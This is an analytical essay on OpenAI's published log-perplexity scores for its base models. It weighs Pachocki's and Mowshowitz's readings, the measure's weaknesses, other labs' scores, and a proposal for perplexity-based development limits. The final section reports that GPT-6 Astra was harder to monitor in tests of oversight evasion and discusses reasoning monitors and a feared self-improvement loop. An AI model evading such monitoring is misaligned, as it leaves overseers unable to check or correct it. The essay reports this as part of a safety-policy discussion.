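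Updates to existing models continued alongside the big runs. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports a gain of 4 points on its index, which put the new version 1 point below Astra at less than a quarter of Astra's cost per task. A week is too short for a new pretraining run, but OpenAI could have been preparing both versions for months. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which more reinforcement learning could explain. It also gained 8 points of accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, which refinement has usually improved less, so OpenAI may have added mid-training or even changed the base model.

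### OpenAI's log-perplexity scores

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He described log-perplexity on held-out data as the company's main way of tracking pretraining for years. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most today. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor measure of their general abilities.

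Pachocki's text gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Press reports on the chart give more precise figures and include some of the later models. The table's last column is 1 divided by the perplexity, which equals the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the true next token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
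|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The fall in perplexity from $e^{0.913}$, or about 2.49, to $e^{0.761}$, or about 2.14, looks small for more than three years of work, but it applies to every token. Over 100 tokens of code, GPT-6.2's base gives the true text about

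$$e^{100 \times (0.913 - 0.761)} = e^{15.2} \approx 4 \text{ million}$$

times the probability that GPT-4's did, if both models split the text into the same tokens.

The improvement was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was much better than either and scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did a year later. The main line of models began improving again with GPT-5.3. Of the 0.152 fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, 0.110 came after GPT-5.4, in less than a year.

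OpenAI attributes this acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems automating the work. However, Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing, took the chart as the first confirmation of this from a closed lab. He expects some future gains to come from fairly dull work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training data. That would make the recent fall in log-perplexity at least partly a result of many small recipe changes, but OpenAI has not listed them.

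### The case that refinement did most of the work

Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The chart is stronger evidence for this than the usual before-and-after comparison. When the base model and the later training both improve, how much credit each gets depends on which is counted first, but if the base stays the same, all the gain comes from the later training. GPT-4 could not have competed with GPT-5.2 on difficult mathematics or long software tasks, yet their base models were almost equally good at predicting OpenAI's code.

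GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar log-perplexity, but GPT-4.5 had only the older kind of post-training. GPT-5.5 had reasoning training and fourteen more months of work, and it ranked first on the Intelligence Index. If the two base models were about equally good, most of the difference between the finished models must come from later training, better harnesses and longer reasoning.

Pretraining research may still have improved while log-perplexity stayed the same, because a company can use better recipes to match the old score with a smaller or cheaper model instead of lowering the score at the same size. The savings make it affordable to run reinforcement learning on millions of attempts and to generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering users. The chart plots scores by date, so it doesn't show this kind of progress. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against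 training FLOP. Newer base models may also have known more recent facts or been better at handling images and sound, which a test on old code would not detect.

For these reasons, Mowshowitz's reading convincingly explains why the finished models became more capable, but it is less convincing about where OpenAI's researchers made progress. It applies only to OpenAI, as he says. Google and Anthropic may have improved their base models more steadily.

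### The case that pretraining creates the abilities

Pachocki interprets the same series in the opposite way. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Abilities that nobody designed appear during this process, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then elicit them. He thinks developers can still separate the emergence of abilities from their elicitation, even though newer methods blur the line between training phases.

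His main example is reasoning. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could already reason productively step by step, which encouraged OpenAI to train specifically for it. On this account, the progress of 2024 and 2025 drew on an ability that pretraining had produced by August 2022. DeepSeek's experience with R1 partly supports him, since similar training on its smaller, weaker base models produced no meaningful gains on competition mathematics.

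His second example is more recent. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki says people who had worked in mathematics found it "deeply surreal". OpenAI used the same kind of problems before and after the change, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the jump.

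The model probably differed in more than its base, though. OpenAI could also have given it more reinforcement learning on mathematics, better tools or more time to think. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account but points out that everything at these companies keeps improving together, so the correlation doesn't establish that lower log-perplexity caused the breakthrough. A direct test would be to apply the newest post-training to a GPT-5.2-quality base and try the same problems with the same budget. If that model also solved them, refinement would explain much of the breakthrough, but if it failed, Pachocki would be right about this case.

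GPT-4.5 is the hardest case for him to explain, since its base was much better than GPT-4's but no comparable set of new abilities was obvious at its release. He could reply that OpenAI never elicited what that base could do. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any disappointing model might have hidden abilities. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. Mowshowitz quotes a blunter remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart.

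Mowshowitz and Pachocki mostly answer different questions. Mowshowitz asks what changed between two releases, and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 the answer is mainly refinement. Pachocki asks what those refinements depended on, and his answer is a base model at least as good as GPT-4's. Since GPT-5.3, both the base models and the later training have improved, so it is again hard to divide the credit between them.

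### Checking the guesses about shared bases

Outsiders had inferred in 2025 and early 2026 that OpenAI built several flagship models on one old base model. The nearly flat stretch of the chart fits that idea well. GPT-5.2 is also unlikely to have been built on GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5's score was much better. But the scores don't prove that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share GPT-4o's parameters, because two separately trained networks can have the same log-perplexity.

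The chart is more informative about GPT-5.2. Some forum contributors had taken its later knowledge cutoff and higher price as signs of a new, larger base. If OpenAI did train one, it was hardly better than GPT-4's at predicting code, which would be a poor result for a larger training run. It seems more likely that OpenAI gave an old base new mid-training or designed a new base to be cheap. One contributor's plot also suggests a problem with the newer data. GPT-5.2 was unusually inaccurate about events from mid-2024 to mid-2025, more so than its predecessors had been about the period their own mid-training covered.

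GPT-5.5 was reportedly the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, which is harder to reconcile with the improvement that began with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.4 had already reached a log-perplexity of 0.871, 0.042 lower than GPT-4's. OpenAI may have partly retrained the base earlier or done a lot of mid-training on an old one, which would also lower log-perplexity, especially if the new data included a lot of code. Pachocki calls the series a measure of pretraining but doesn't specify whether OpenAI tested each model before or after mid-training. If it was after, some of the fall credited to better pretraining came from mid-training.

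### Weaknesses of the measure

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to one called o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The effect could be substantial. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. The total negative log-probability would then be spread over fewer tokens, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score

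$$\frac{0.913}{0.95} \approx 0.961$$

A later model that scored 0.913 with the new tokenizer would look no better than GPT-4 but would have improved by 0.048 on the new scale, nearly a third of the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. An uncorrected tokenizer change would hide pretraining progress between 2023 and 2025 and make refinement look more important than it was. It would not explain the acceleration in 2026, as long as the recent models all use the same tokenizer.

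The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Random error alone is unlikely to produce the recent fall. If the scores for individual tokens varied with a standard deviation of 2 and the snapshot had just 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be

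$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.006$$

Neighboring tokens in code aren't independent, so the real error would be larger. But every model is tested on the same text, which makes differences between models more reliable.

A small, narrow sample can mislead even when the arithmetic is precise. Programmers adopt new libraries and styles over time, so a newer model may predict a recent snapshot of code better because its training data includes more code of that kind, not because it is more intelligent. If OpenAI's engineers used AI to write parts of the snapshot, models trained on similar output could predict those parts especially well. Testing the models on several kinds of text, including text written after every model's cutoff, would help rule out these explanations.

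The unknown floor also makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. If the floor were 0.4, the avoidable loss would have fallen 30%, from 0.513 for GPT-4 to 0.361 for GPT-6.2. If it were 0.6, the same scores would mean a 49% fall. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, while each small improvement brings a bigger gain in ability. That may be true, but then neither a steep curve nor a flat one would count against his view that the measure tracks intelligence.

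Google DeepMind researchers, among them Petar Veličković, make a different objection, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* summarizes as a low score not proving accuracy. An invented example with ten tokens shows how the two can come apart:

| | Probability given to the true token | Log-perplexity | Times the true token is the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% at all ten places | 0.51 | 10 |
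| Model B | 95% at nine places, 40% at one | 0.14 | 9 |

At the tenth place, model B gives 60% probability to a wrong token. Its log-perplexity is still much better because it is so confident elsewhere, but if it always chooses the most probable token, the program it writes will contain a mistake, which can be enough to stop the program from running. Over large amounts of ordinary text, accuracy and log-perplexity usually improve together, so this objection applies more to comparisons between two similar models than to the long fall in log-perplexity from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2.

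### Scores from other developers

Microsoft soon published a result for MAI-2 Base, which it had tested on the same code with OpenAI's permission. The model got 0.819, a perplexity of about 2.27. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this was in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol and that the two companies' numbers were directly comparable because their models use the same tokenizer. The result is mildly reassuring about the test, since a model from another company also did well on OpenAI's code.

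It could also help settle the argument about credit. If two bases have nearly the same score, any large difference between the finished models must come mainly from later training and software, or from qualities of the base that this test doesn't measure. But Microsoft's special access doesn't solve the general problem. Other developers have different tokenizers and no permission to use OpenAI's code, and if OpenAI shared the snapshot widely, it might end up in somebody's training data.

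Anthropic had not published comparable scores by the time of Mowshowitz's post. He called on the company to publish them, but acknowledged that US securities law might make this risky during the quiet period after its stock market listing, which was due to last until December 14. The nearest outside evidence on Anthropic's rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR had access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

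That explanation differs from OpenAI's, which gave automation a smaller role. The companies may really differ, but their explanations also cover different things. METR measured task performance, which reflects refinement as well as better bases, while OpenAI was explaining a fall in log-perplexity. AI assistance could be speeding up post-training much more than pretraining. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether its bases improved in the same way as OpenAI's. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains log-perplexity scores, though he has no inside information.

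### Limits based on log-perplexity

Pachocki published the scores partly to argue for common limits on AI development. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Monitoring was already a practical problem for OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. At the launch, Pachocki told reporters that the company would have to extend its existing monitoring, add methods that examine activity inside the network, or get models to write out more of their reasoning.

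Pachocki is worried about a feedback loop in which better models find better ideas for pretraining, and those ideas produce still better models. He thinks that an avalanche of pretraining advances like the one in mathematics could conceivably begin in 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably would not keep up. He expects more transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of roughly 2. At the pace of improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2, OpenAI would lower log-perplexity from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in less than four months.

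A limit on log-perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws because it accounts for gains in compute efficiency. If a company finds a recipe that needs only a tenth of the compute, its next model can stay below a compute threshold, but its log-perplexity will still improve. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity made this point and argued that such gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around.

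Pachocki's proposal is still an outline, with no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in the post or in early coverage that another developer had agreed to the proposal. Suleyman later supported OpenAI's transparency and called for better coordination, but publishing a score is a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit. Unless the rules covered mid-training, a company might stay above an agreed score by leaving code out of its first training run and adding it later.

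Refinement is the biggest gap in the plan, because better reasoning does not show up in a model's log-perplexity. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, at 0.90, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, which most people found only modestly better than its predecessors. It would probably have allowed GPT-5.2, even though reasoning training had made that model far more capable than GPT-4.

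Changing the harness can quickly have a similar effect. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which deletes the model's reasoning after every move. The same model, with the same log-perplexity, scored 99.9% with a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning.

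The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to detect gains like these. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, which reflect refinements as well as better base models. But these tests can miss abilities that a later harness or a few more weeks of reinforcement learning will bring out. A limit on log-perplexity, by contrast, applies before anyone has found the best way to use the model.
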